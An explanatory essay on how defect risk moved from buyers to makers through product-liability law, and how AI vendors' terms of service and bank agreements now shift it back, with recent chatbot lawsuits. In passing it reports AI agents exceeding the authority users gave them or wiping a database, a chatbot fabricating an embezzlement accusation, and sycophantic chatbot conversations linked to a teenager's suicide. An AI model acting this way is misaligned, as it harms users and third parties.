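# Caveat emptor, product liability and who pays when an AI product fails

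## How the risk of defects moved from buyers to makers

Caveat emptor, Latin for "let the buyer beware", is an old rule of the common law, the judge-made law of England and the countries that inherited it. Under this rule, the buyer bears the loss from a defect unless the seller committed fraud or gave a warranty (a promise about the thing sold). Product liability is a newer body of law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for the injuries their defective products cause. From about 1815 to 1965, judges and legislators in England and the United States shifted much of the risk of defects from buyers to makers. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) now write contracts that shift some of that risk back to buyers.

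In 1603 an English court ruled on the claim of a man named Lopus, who had paid £100 for what was supposed to be a bezoar, a stony mass from an animal's gut that people then believed could heal. The stone was not a bezoar, and Lopus had to bear the loss. A small firm today might subscribe to an AI bookkeeping tool that miscalculates its payroll taxes for a year and leaves it with a bill for penalties. The firm may well bear its loss too, but that now depends on its contract with the tool's vendor, on whether the error cost money or hurt somebody, and on which legal claim the firm brings.

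### The rule in two cases

Lopus bought his stone from Chandelor, a goldsmith, who told him it was a bezoar. His claim failed because he did not allege in writing either that Chandelor knew the statement was false or that Chandelor had warranted it to be true. The judges considered only the wording of the claim and heard no evidence about the stone or the sale. *Chandelor v. Lopus* therefore decided less than its later fame suggests. It held that a seller's statement about his goods was not in itself a warranty, and that a buyer who relied on such a statement had to allege something more.

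Two centuries later, American judges treated the case as settling the matter. In *Seixas and Seixas v. Woods*, decided by the Supreme Court of New York in 1804, Woods was the local agent of a trading house in New Providence. He had advertised, invoiced and billed a cargo as brazilletto, a valuable wood, but it was peachum, which was nearly worthless. Neither side knew this, and the buyers' representative had picked out the wood as it came off the ship. When the buyers discovered the mistake, they offered to return the wood and asked for their money back. Woods had already sent the proceeds on, and he refused.

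The court gave judgment for Woods, with Chief Justice Lewis dissenting. Justice Thompson could find no common-law decision that let a buyer recover without an express warranty or fraud. In his view, a fair price did not imply sound goods, and the word "brazilletto" on a bill was only a description. He also defended the rule because the buyers could have observed the defect, and making them bear the loss would teach caution. A buyer who doubted his own judgment could ask for a warranty. Justice Kent agreed that without warranty or deceit "the purchaser purchases at his peril". But the civil law, the tradition descending from Rome, held sellers answerable for hidden defects, and Kent wrote that if the question were new he would "be overcome by the reasoning of the Civilians". He followed the English cases because he took them to be old and uniform.

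### How old the rule was

They were neither, or at least much less so than Kent supposed. The legal scholar Walton Hamilton disputed the maxim's ancient origins in a 1931 article, *The Ancient Maxim Caveat Emptor*, which Cahan (1966) quotes at length in *Caveat Emptor*. In Hamilton's account, the phrase would have puzzled people of the Middle Ages, because church and civil authorities controlled their markets. He thought it arose among peddlers and other travelling traders who escaped that control, and whose cheated buyers had no practical hope of redress. Judges later presented this folk wisdom as ancient law. Some of this is conjecture, and Hamilton admitted that nobody knows how the phrase was coined. Cahan adds that it appears in no surviving Roman text and that early American courts did most to expand the maxim.

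Stronger evidence comes from the authorities that Kent himself cited. Jones (1964), in *Back to Contract?*, looked up the eight that Kent used to show that the law had not changed between 1603 and 1802. One was a passage on warranties of land, and others concerned a vicarage, a lease, the rents of houses and, apparently, the damming of a navigable stream. Only two involved the sale of goods, both of them horses, and in one of those the complaint was that the horse belonged to someone else. Jones did not accuse Kent of bad faith. There were few sales cases to cite because merchants mostly took their disputes elsewhere, and Jones found only seven among roughly 740 cases in one set of eighteenth-century reports.

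Caveat emptor was therefore still new as a general law of commerce in 1804. It later became general in the United States. The same New York court followed *Seixas* in *Swett v. Colgate* in 1822, and the US Supreme Court reported in 1870, in a passage Cahan quotes, that every common-law state except South Carolina accepted the doctrine. By then, English judges had been limiting the doctrine for half a century.

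### Promises that the law supplies

Courts shifted the risk of defects away from buyers through the implied warranty, a promise of basic quality or fitness that the law reads into a sale even though the seller never made it. Corman's *Implied Sales Warranty of Fitness For Particular Purpose* traces the first of these to 1815, when Lord Ellenborough held that goods must be merchantable, which then meant that a trader could resell them. Around the same time, Corman notes, commerce, navigation and manufacture first employed more of the English population than farming and mining. Buyers were ordering goods they had not seen, so a rule that relied on them to inspect the goods was of little use.

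The English courts abandoned caveat emptor gradually. *Implied Conditions As To Quality Or Fitness* sets out a judgment of the Court of Queen's Bench that kept the maxim for existing goods the buyer could inspect, even where no inspection would have revealed the defect. The judgment already singled out makers, however, by stating that the rule applied "at least where the seller is neither the grower nor the manufacturer".

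Parliament put the judges' exceptions into the Sale of Goods Act 1893. Under the Act, a sale still carried no implied promise of quality by default, but there were two large exceptions. Goods had to be fit for a purpose that the buyer had made known while relying on the seller's skill, and goods bought by description from a dealer in such goods had to be of merchantable quality. In the United States, section 2-314 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states adopted in the mid-twentieth century, reversed that default. A merchant who sells goods of a certain kind promises, by selling them, that they are fit for their ordinary purposes. Under a neighbouring section, a description that forms part of the bargain is an express warranty, so the buyers in *Seixas* would win today.

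A contract that said nothing about defects thus came to favour the buyer. But these warranties were default rules, which a seller could exclude with the right wording. They were also part of contract law, so on the usual view a person who had bought nothing from the maker had no promise to enforce.

### Privity and its fall

Lawyers call the direct contractual link between two parties privity. In the classic English case, *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), Wright had contracted with the Postmaster-General to supply mail coaches and keep them in repair. A coach broke down and lamed its driver, Winterbottom, who worked for a different contractor. The court rejected Winterbottom's claim because Wright owed his duty of repair to the Postmaster-General, and the judges feared that if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and passer-by.

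Generations of American law students were taught that this rule shielded manufacturers until 1916, when the New York Court of Appeals decided *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* Buick had sold a car to a dealer, who sold it to MacPherson. The car threw him out when a wooden wheel, which Buick had bought from another company, collapsed. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer must take care, even without a contract with the user, if a carelessly made product will foreseeably endanger people and the manufacturer knows that someone other than the first buyer will use it without new tests. Cardozo wrote of that duty, "We have put its source in the law." The torts scholar William Prosser later pictured him "wielding a mighty axe" against the privity rule.

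*A Revisionist History of Products Liability* disputes most of this story. In its survey of reported state cases from 1850 to 1916, appellate courts consistently let injured people sue manufacturers for negligence (a failure to take reasonable care), whether or not they had bought the product directly from the manufacturer. Defendants repeatedly argued lack of privity and usually lost, in cases about mislabelled medicine, clothing dye, canned meat and a folding bed. The doctrine had more force in disputes over services and sometimes in claims by injured workers. On this evidence, *MacPherson* restated the prevailing rule in a memorable form.

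The correction concerns only negligence claims for injury. American law was probably never as harsh on injured people as the textbooks say, but this does not show that a disappointed buyer could enforce a warranty against a distant maker. Buyers with a bad bargain still relied mainly on their contract. In 1865, in one of the minority of decisions that did apply privity, an Ohio court refused to let a man who had bought diseased sheep second-hand sue the original seller.

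### From negligence to strict liability

Even without a privity barrier, the injured person still had to show that the maker had been careless. The Supreme Court of California's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944) showed how awkward this could be. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles from a case to a refrigerator when the fourth bottle broke in her hand, leaving a five-inch cut through nerves, blood vessels and muscle. A later case history, also titled *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, records that workers' compensation paid her $42.60, less than her medical bills and lost wages. The jury awarded her $2,900.

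She could not identify a specific careless act. The majority upheld her award under res ipsa loquitur, a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without it. An engineer testified that the glass manufacturer tested about one in 600 new bottles at 450 pounds per square inch, while a filled bottle held less than 50, and that the tests were nearly infallible. But the bottler refilled used bottles without repeating the tests. The majority wrote that if retesting was impracticable, the bottler should not reuse the bottles.

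Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but argued that the court should openly impose liability without fault, since a jury that could find negligence whatever the evidence of care was already doing so. Warranty law also imposed such liability indirectly. A shop was liable to its customer for an unsafe product without proof of fault, and then recovered from the wholesaler or manufacturer in a second lawsuit. In an opinion that no other justice joined, Traynor proposed that a manufacturer be liable whenever a product it puts on the market, knowing that people will use it without inspection, has a defect that injures someone.

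Traynor's reasons became the standard ones. The first was that buyers cannot inspect. *History of Products-Liability Law* (2016), a textbook chapter from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, observes that an ordinary person in the 1870s could judge whether a horse-drawn buggy was well built. Nobody can judge the glass of a sealed bottle that way. Thompson had left the loss with buyers in 1804 because they could have inspected the goods, and the same reasoning led Traynor to put it on the maker when the user could not. Traynor also argued that an injured person cannot easily rebut a manufacturer's evidence about its own factory. The manufacturer, he added, "can anticipate some hazards and guard against the recurrence of others", and it can insure against the remaining injuries and spread their cost across its customers, where a single victim might face ruin. His opinion offers no figures for any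 of this. The argument about inspection is the most secure, since it rests on common experience. He left open the empirical question of how far strict liability prevents accidents that a negligence rule would not.

Warranty law moved the risk to makers first. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), the steering of a new Plymouth failed ten days after delivery, and the buyer's wife, who was driving, hit a wall. She could not prove negligence. Small print on the back of the purchase order disclaimed every warranty except a promise to replace defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles. The Supreme Court of New Jersey held that the maker's implied warranty protected her although she had signed nothing, and it refused to enforce the disclaimer. Nearly all American car makers used the same form, drafted by their trade association, so a buyer who disliked the terms could not get better ones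 from another maker. The court objected to the disclaimer because the buyer could neither bargain over it nor avoid it, and because a defective car could kill. It did not reject disclaimers in general.

Three years later the Supreme Court of California, Traynor's own court, adopted his view in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963). The opinion, reprinted in CALI's *Strict Products Liability*, recounts that the plaintiff had seen a demonstration of the Shopsmith, a home power tool that worked as a saw, drill and lathe, and had read the maker's brochure. His wife gave him one for Christmas in 1955. He was turning wood on it when the piece flew out and struck his forehead. The maker objected that he had waited too long to give the notice that warranty law required. Traynor, now writing for a unanimous court, answered that the claim did not depend on warranty. A manufacturer was strictly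 liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for injuries from a defect in its product, and the rules of sales law, including a seller's power to disclaim, did not apply.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, generalised the idea in 1965 in section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts. A Restatement binds nobody until a court adopts it, but most state courts adopted this one. Under section 402A, a business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" is liable for physical harm to the user or the user's property. It is liable even if it took all possible care, and even if the user bought nothing from it.

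### What counts as a defect

Liability without fault still requires a defect, and courts came to recognise three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. A design defect is a danger in the design itself, so every unit has it. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or to tell users about a risk.

Strict liability works well for the cracked bottle because a court can compare it with the bottle the maker meant to produce. A court has no such standard for a design. Every car could be safer if it were slower or heavier, so someone has to decide when the trade-off was wrong. The Institute's Third Restatement, published in 1998, therefore kept strict liability for manufacturing defects but changed the test for design and warnings. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced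 the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. A similar test of reasonableness applies to warnings. Under both tests, a court comes close to asking whether the maker was careless. Not every state agreed. California, for example, still lets some plaintiffs win by showing that a product failed in a way ordinary consumers would not expect. Copies of a program are normally identical, so a complaint about software will usually concern design or warnings, where the law has moved back towards fault.

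### Three legal routes

An injured or disappointed person today may therefore have three claims, and the same facts can support one and defeat another. Warranty is a contract claim. The plaintiff must show that the product fell short of an express or implied promise, but not that anyone was careless. Warranty can cover purely financial loss, so it is the natural claim for the firm with the payroll penalties, but it is also the claim that the vendor's contract can most directly restrict.

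A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot can sue the developer of its AI system for negligence, even if she never agreed to the developer's terms. But she has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury, and much of the evidence will be in the developer's own records.

Under strict product liability, the pedestrian would have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her. In many states, proving a design defect means identifying a safer design the developer could reasonably have used. Strict liability offers the bookkeeping firm little help, because section 402A covers only physical harm. Nobody was hurt and nothing else the firm owned was damaged, so its loss is what lawyers call pure economic loss.

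## What AI vendors' contracts do with the risk

The firm with the payroll penalties still has a warranty claim, but its vendor has probably written a contract to defeat it. Suppose the firm pays $50 a month for the bookkeeping tool and the penalties come to $30,000. Nobody at the firm read the terms before clicking "I agree", which is normal. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) cites research in which 0.2% of a large sample of internet users opened the linked terms. American courts generally treat the click as consent anyway.

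### The clauses and the claims they remove

The vendor's disclaimer of warranties damages the firm's case most. Anthropic, for example, supplies its Claude models to consumers "as is" and "as available". Such wording excludes the implied warranties, so the firm can no longer argue that the law requires a bookkeeping tool to be fit for bookkeeping.

Vendors then make the customer responsible for checking the output. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate. One version of OpenAI's general terms of use, as quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, also has users agree not to "rely on output as a sole source of truth". This duty lets the vendor argue that the customer caused its own loss by relying on output it had promised to check, though the duty does not defeat a claim by itself.

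An assumption-of-risk clause is aimed at negligence claims. Anthropic's clause puts use of the service "solely at your own risk", as quoted in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026). Adobe's terms for Firefly, an image generator, go further and disclaim all liability for actions resulting from the customer's use. Newman and Sawicki had not seen waivers that broad in earlier studies, and they think it is unclear whether courts will enforce them.

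A merger clause makes the written terms the whole agreement and excludes earlier promises, such as a salesman's assurance to the firm that the tool handled payroll tax in every state. American courts usually enforce these clauses too.

If a claim survives all this, two more clauses limit what the customer can recover. OpenAI's ChatGPT terms exclude "indirect, incidental, special, consequential, or exemplary damages", including lost profits and data. A court might well class the tax penalties as consequential, since they arose from what the firm did with the tool's figures. The liability cap then limits what the vendor will pay for any remaining losses. Anthropic's consumer cap is the greater of $100 and what the customer paid. OpenAI's is similar, according to ConductAtlas, and counts the previous 12 months' payments. On those terms the bookkeeping firm could recover at most $600, or 2% of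 its loss. Adobe counts only three months' payments, which would reduce that to $150.

An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses or legal costs from a stated kind of claim. Under most AI vendors' terms, the user makes this promise to the vendor. Users of Cursor, a programming tool, must "defend and indemnify" its maker against claims arising from unauthorised use, breaches of law or content they submit. JetBrains, another maker of programming tools, requires an indemnity that also covers claims about the user's outputs. People who never agreed to a vendor's terms can still sue the vendor, but if the indemnity covers their claim, the vendor can recover its losses or legal costs from the customer.

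Arbitration clauses move disputes from the courts to a private arbitrator, and class waivers stop users from suing as a group. A class waiver matters most when the contract also caps the vendor's liability, because few people will hire a lawyer to recover $600. Ten thousand customers with the same faulty payroll calculation might together have a case worth bringing, but the waiver means each must bring a claim alone.

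### How common the clauses are

Newman and Sawicki counted these clauses in the terms of 86 generative AI tools. They combined a venture-capital firm's list of the 50 most visited AI websites with a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to follow. They had 100 products after removing overlaps and one product that had closed, then dropped 14 that did not suit the study. Research assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025. At least two assistants read each set, and the two professors resolved the assistants' disagreements.

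| Clause | Effect on the user | Tools with the clause, out of 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of warranties | Loses warranty claims | 84 (97.7%) |
| Assumption of risk | Loses negligence claims | 73 (84.9%) |
| Merger clause | Loses claims based on earlier promises | 58 (67.4%) |
| Excluded types of damages | Cannot recover lost profits and similar losses | 83 (96.5%) |
| Fixed or capped damages | Cannot recover more than a set amount | 72 (83.7%) |
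| Indemnity from the user | Pays for some claims against the vendor | 75 (87.2%) |
| Arbitration | Must take most disputes out of court | 47 (54.7%) |
| Class waiver | Cannot sue as part of a group | 44 (51.2%) |

Each clause in the table appears in the terms of at least half the tools, and 50 of the 86 combine the first three. Of the 75 tools whose terms require users to indemnify the vendor, 60 apply the indemnity to claims arising from use of the service in general. Only 10 expressly name AI output, though the general wording could also cover a claim about output. Two vendors promise users some protection if an output infringes copyright. Nearly all the terms let one side change them without the other's consent, and 76 expressly give that power to the vendor.

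Arbitration clauses are less common in the terms of AI tools than in other online terms. For comparison, Newman and Sawicki use an earlier survey by the law professor Andrea Boyack, which found arbitration clauses in 66% of the online terms it covered, across several industries. Of the 47 AI tools with such a clause, 36 also let some disputes go to court, most often small claims. OpenAI gives new users 30 days to opt out of arbitration.

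These figures describe what the contracts say, and courts may not enforce every clause counted. The study also groups caps on liability under "liquidated damages", a term lawyers normally use for a sum fixed in advance as compensation for a breach. Courts ask whether such a sum was a reasonable estimate. Most of the 72 clauses set a maximum instead, and courts usually judge those by different rules. The sample leaves out four products for large organisations because their vendors rely heavily on private contracts, so it doesn't show what terms a bank or a hospital group could negotiate.

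Two smaller studies found much the same. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the terms that six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, offered to a consumer in the European Union in November 2025. All six disclaimed any assurance of quality and made the user liable for outputs, whether or not the user paid. None explained how a user could control those outputs. Treude compared 14 documents covering nine programming assistants, as they stood in February 2026, and also found that vendors gave users both rights in the output and responsibility for its correctness.

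### When the AI acts for the customer

A duty to check outputs works only if someone sees them before they do harm, and AI agents, which carry out tasks such as buying goods or moving money, may act first. Vendors have mostly extended their existing terms to cover agents. Anthropic's "own risk" clause already covers "Actions", defined to include the software's manipulation of other systems. OpenAI changed its terms for its Dots agents on 30 September 2026. According to ConductAtlas's summary, users must now give clear instructions, set limits and monitor what the agents do, and they are liable for the agents' transactions.

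Banks, whose systems customers' AI agents use, have also drafted terms on the risk. Under JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use*, a customer who lets an AI agent into the bank's systems is responsible for its errors, even if it "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it". Hong (2026) reported in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced in October 2026 that it was blocking outside agents from customer accounts altogether. Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026) described warnings from two more banks the following month. Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

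A customer whose AI agent makes a mistaken payment may recover little from either the bank or the agent's vendor. If the agent misreads an instruction and sends $5,000 to the wrong supplier, the bank may treat the payment as authorised by the customer, and the vendor has disclaimed its warranties and capped its liability at a few months' fees. Federal law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic payments, but that protection is weaker when the consumer gave the agent access.

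### When American courts enforce the terms

Under section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller of goods who wants to exclude the implied warranty of merchantability in writing must use the word "merchantability" and make the clause conspicuous, which is why vendors put it in capitals. The seller can instead use "as is" or a similar phrase that an ordinary buyer would understand to mean there are no implied warranties. Newman and Sawicki found that the AI disclaimers generally meet these requirements. Readers may still not understand the clause, and Treude doubts that capital letters do much to help programmers understand it.

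Section 2-316 may not apply to online AI at all. The Code's sales rules cover "goods", meaning movable things. Courts have often treated packaged software as goods, but a subscriber to an online model gets access to a system on someone else's computers, which looks more like a service. If the Code does not apply, the vendor cannot rely on its rules for disclaimers, but the customer also loses the implied warranty of merchantability, which comes from the same part of the Code. A customer who bought a service may have only a promise of reasonable care, and the vendor will have disclaimed that as well.

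*M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corp.*, which the Supreme Court of Washington decided in 2000, shows how the rules work when software costs a business money. Mortenson, a construction contractor, used Timberline's program to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle hospital. The program malfunctioned repeatedly on the day of the bid, but Mortenson submitted the bid and won the job. It then found that its bid was about $1.95 million lower than intended. Timberline already knew of the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers.

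Mortenson sued for breach of warranty. Timberline pointed to the licence printed on the disk packaging and in the manuals, which excluded consequential damages and limited recovery to the licence fee. Mortenson replied that it had agreed to a purchase order with no such limit and had never seen the licence. The court held that the licence was part of the contract because Mortenson had used the software after having the chance to read the terms and return it. A dissenting justice thought the purchase order had already completed the deal.

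Mortenson also argued that the limit was unconscionable, meaning so unfair that a court may refuse to enforce it. Courts usually look at both how the parties made the contract and how harsh its terms are. The Washington court saw nothing improper in either. Such limits were common in the software trade, Mortenson was an experienced business, and the clause allocated a risk that neither side could measure in advance. The court judged fairness as of when the contract was made, so the size of the later loss did not help Mortenson.

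The parties in *Mortenson* agreed that the Code's sales rules governed the software, so the decision does not settle whether those rules cover online AI. Its ruling on the liability limit weakens the case of the bookkeeping firm, which clicked its agreement before it used the tool. The firm could argue that it is small, had no lawyer and found the same clause everywhere it looked. A similar argument about bargaining power succeeded in *Henningsen*, but that case involved a consumer and a car that could kill. The Code likewise presumes that excluding consequential damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, but makes no such presumption for commercial loss.

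Consumers have some further protection. A minor can usually cancel a contract, including its arbitration clause, which matters for chatbots that teenagers use, but some courts have refused to let minors cancel the inconvenient terms while they keep using the service. The federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 forbids a company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product from disclaiming the implied warranties. But the Act covers tangible products, and an AI vendor can avoid it by giving no written warranty. Some states go further. Massachusetts does not let sellers of consumer goods exclude implied warranties, although it is unclear there too whether online AI counts as goods. State laws against deceptive business practices do not depend on whether the product counts as goods.

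The bookkeeping firm has a more promising claim based on the vendor's advertising. A factual statement in an advertisement can become an express warranty, and a general disclaimer cannot cancel a warranty it contradicts. "Calculates payroll tax in all 50 states" would probably qualify, while "the smartest bookkeeper you'll ever hire" would not. The vendor can respond by citing the merger clause, which can keep earlier statements out of the contract. The firm's position is better if the vendor repeats the statement in the terms or in documents that form part of them. Even then, the liability cap limits what the firm can recover unless the firm can defeat it.

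### Unfair terms in Europe and Britain

European consumers are in a stronger position. Under the European Union's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term that the parties did not individually negotiate does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Pandit and colleagues argue that several AI terms may fail this test because they make users answer for outputs that only the provider can control. They are firmer about the Chinese service DeepSeek, whose terms applied only Chinese law wherever the consumer lived, and call that clause unfair. This is the researchers' reading rather than a court ruling. The directive would not help the bookkeeping firm, which is not a consumer. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content that consumers pay for to be of satisfactory quality, and a trader cannot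 exclude that duty. British businesses have some protection too, because the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a court ask whether a cap on liability in a supplier's standard terms was reasonable, an easier test for a customer to meet than unconscionability.

### A disclaimer as a warning

Disclaimers can also affect people who never agreed to them. A Georgia trial court decided one such case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a gun-rights group's lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon found that the summary was wrong and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

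OpenAI could not enforce its terms of use against Walters as a contract, because Riehl was the one using ChatGPT. But its warnings helped it defend against the defamation claim. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact, and the court held that a reader in Riehl's position would not have. OpenAI had told users that ChatGPT could be wrong, a response in the same conversation had warned Riehl that ChatGPT could not open the linked document, and he knew from experience that its responses could contain fabrications. The court also ruled for OpenAI because Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and, separately, because he was not entitled to damages.

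The decision binds no other court, and its reasoning depends heavily on the fact that Riehl did not believe the summary. If he had believed it and passed it on to Walters's employer, OpenAI's general warning would have carried less weight. Even so, a disclaimer can give a vendor some protection against a person whose rights the disclaimer could not waive.

### Is this caveat emptor again?

The bookkeeping firm is in nearly the same position as the buyers in *Seixas* in 1804. It paid for one thing, received another and bears the loss. The buyers in *Seixas* lost because their contract was silent on warranties, whereas a vendor selling goods today has to exclude them, and the exclusion can fail if the clause is hard to notice or the buyer is a consumer whom the law protects from such exclusions.

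The default warranty of merchantability probably does little to protect customers when the terms of 84 of 86 AI tools exclude warranties. Justice Thompson's doubtful buyer could at least ask the seller for a warranty, but a person signing up for a chatbot has nobody to ask. If courts come to treat online AI as a service, vendors may have no warranty of merchantability to exclude, and the default would move some way back in the seller's favour.

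The duty to check outputs relies on the same reasoning as Thompson's argument about inspection. That is sometimes fair, since a lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot has cited. But the bookkeeping firm bought its tool to avoid working out payroll tax itself, and it would have to do that work anyway to check every figure. It also can't examine the system that produced the figures. Pandit and colleagues point out that providers add their own instructions to what a user types, and that a user who gets a bad result can only change the input and try again.

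In other respects the vendors' terms are harsher than the old rule. Caveat emptor always made exceptions for fraud and express warranties, but a merger clause can remove an express promise that the seller made before the contract. Newman and Sawicki report that courts increasingly let warranty exclusions defeat even claims of deliberate misrepresentation. They rely on an article in a business-law journal, though, and a consumer would have better arguments against such an exclusion than a company that negotiated its deal. Indemnities have no counterpart in the old rule. The buyers in *Seixas* lost the value of their wood, but they did not have to pay Woods's lawyers if somebody else sued him.

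Large customers can get better terms. Customers usually indemnify the vendor, but OpenAI, for example, offers to indemnify enterprise customers against some claims about outputs. As Treude notes, the customer loses that protection if it "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. A large company can assign staff to meet that condition and lawyers to negotiate the other terms, while the bookkeeping firm paying $50 a month will get the standard contract.

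## Which injuries product liability reaches despite the contract

The bookkeeping firm's contract decides most of its case because the firm lost only money. If similar software steered a delivery robot into a pedestrian, the same clauses would protect the vendor much less. In most American states, a disclaimer would not defeat the pedestrian's strict liability claim even if she had clicked "I agree".

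### How far a disclaimer goes

Under comment m of the official commentary on section 402A, an injured consumer can sue despite any disclaimer, whether it is in the sales contract or attached to the product. Section 18 of the Third Restatement keeps this rule for new products that injure people. Its commentary leaves open whether consumers with full information and real bargaining power could give up some protection in return for a benefit, but hardly anyone who signs up for a chatbot is in that position. An arbitration clause may still bind a user, because it changes only who hears the claim.

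Strict liability protects bystanders too. The Supreme Court of California extended it to them in 1969, partly because a bystander has even less chance than a buyer to inspect a product.

Product liability usually doesn't cover purely financial losses. In *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered four oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines for repair costs and lost income after the turbines malfunctioned and damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no tort duty to prevent a product from damaging itself. Buyers can bargain over that risk, and without some limit on tort claims, the Court wrote, "contract law would drown in a sea of tort". The decision concerned maritime law, but most states apply a similar economic loss rule. Traynor had reached much the same conclusion in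 a 1965 case about a truck that bounced, two years after *Greenman*.

| Who suffers the loss | Bodily injury | Damage to other property | Money only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Strict liability or negligence; a disclaimer does not bar strict liability | Strict liability or negligence; courts are less uniform about disclaimers | Warranty or consumer law, within the contract's limits |
| Business customer | Its injured workers can sue the maker in strict liability or negligence | Strict liability or negligence, but courts often enforce contract limits between businesses | Warranty, within the contract's limits |
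| Third party | Strict liability or negligence; the vendor's terms do not apply | Strict liability or negligence; the vendor's terms do not apply | Usually nothing in product liability; sometimes another law, such as defamation |

Some AI failures don't fit clearly into these categories. An agent that wipes a customer's database destroys something valuable, but American courts have not settled whether data counts as property under product liability law. A user who develops delusions suffers more than a financial loss, but courts are more wary of claims for psychological injury without physical harm.

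### Is a chatbot a product?

Every strict liability claim in the table depends on the AI being a product. If a court treats it as a service, an injured user has to claim negligence instead, and the contract can block that claim because many states enforce waivers of ordinary negligence, within limits. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the Supreme Court of California refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had required a patient to sign, because the public needed the service and patients could not bargain over the waiver. To enforce a similar waiver, a chatbot vendor would have to argue that its own service is less essential.

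SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property. The definition also covers things that people distribute and use in a similar way, such as electricity. This test is easy to apply to AI inside a robot, a car or a medical device, because the machine is tangible. A chatbot that people reach through a browser is not tangible, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* says courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product.

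Courts have also mostly kept information out of the definition of a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick mushrooms, ate them and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products and which it compared to a compass. It suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom could be compared to either the book or the charts.

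Another appeals court took the narrower view in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), which concerned an algorithm that New Jersey judges used to assess defendants before trial. A mother sued after a man the state had released days earlier allegedly killed her son. The court rejected her product claim because the developer did not distribute the tool commercially and because information and recommendations are not products.

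Judges have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a federal judge in California, hearing hundreds of suits together, refused to classify whole platforms and instead asked whether each feature resembled a tangible product or an expression of ideas. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) explain in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* that the plaintiffs had made this possible by challenging design features rather than what other users posted. The same year, a California state judge held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims proceed. In March 2026 a jury in the state litigation awarded one plaintiff $6 million. A plaintiff who loses the product argument can therefore still win, but must prove negligence.

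### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The leading American ruling on chatbots came in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become obsessed with the characters and told them about his suicidal thoughts. The company asked Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, to dismiss the case, arguing in part that software is not a tangible good.

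Conway allowed the design claims to proceed. She held that the app was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted by Morrison Foerster). She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. At that stage, she also declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech under the First Amendment.

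Her distinction is easy to apply to some complaints. A complaint that the app did not check users' ages concerns design, and a complaint that a character made a cruel remark concerns expression. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, is harder to classify because it results from the developer's training but reaches the user only as words. Many later claims depend on whether it counts as design or expression.

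Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true and did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. In July 2025 she refused to certify an early appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The case settled in January 2026 as part of a package covering suits in four states. The newsletter scenarica points out that, because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Other judges may follow it but are not bound by it.

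### The ChatGPT cases in California

The next test will probably come in San Francisco. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy brought 12 suits against OpenAI into one proceeding, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported the move, but two of the plaintiffs opposed it. Murphy paused the cases until a coordination judge could take over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the coordination judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more suits that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed in October and expect to join the proceeding.

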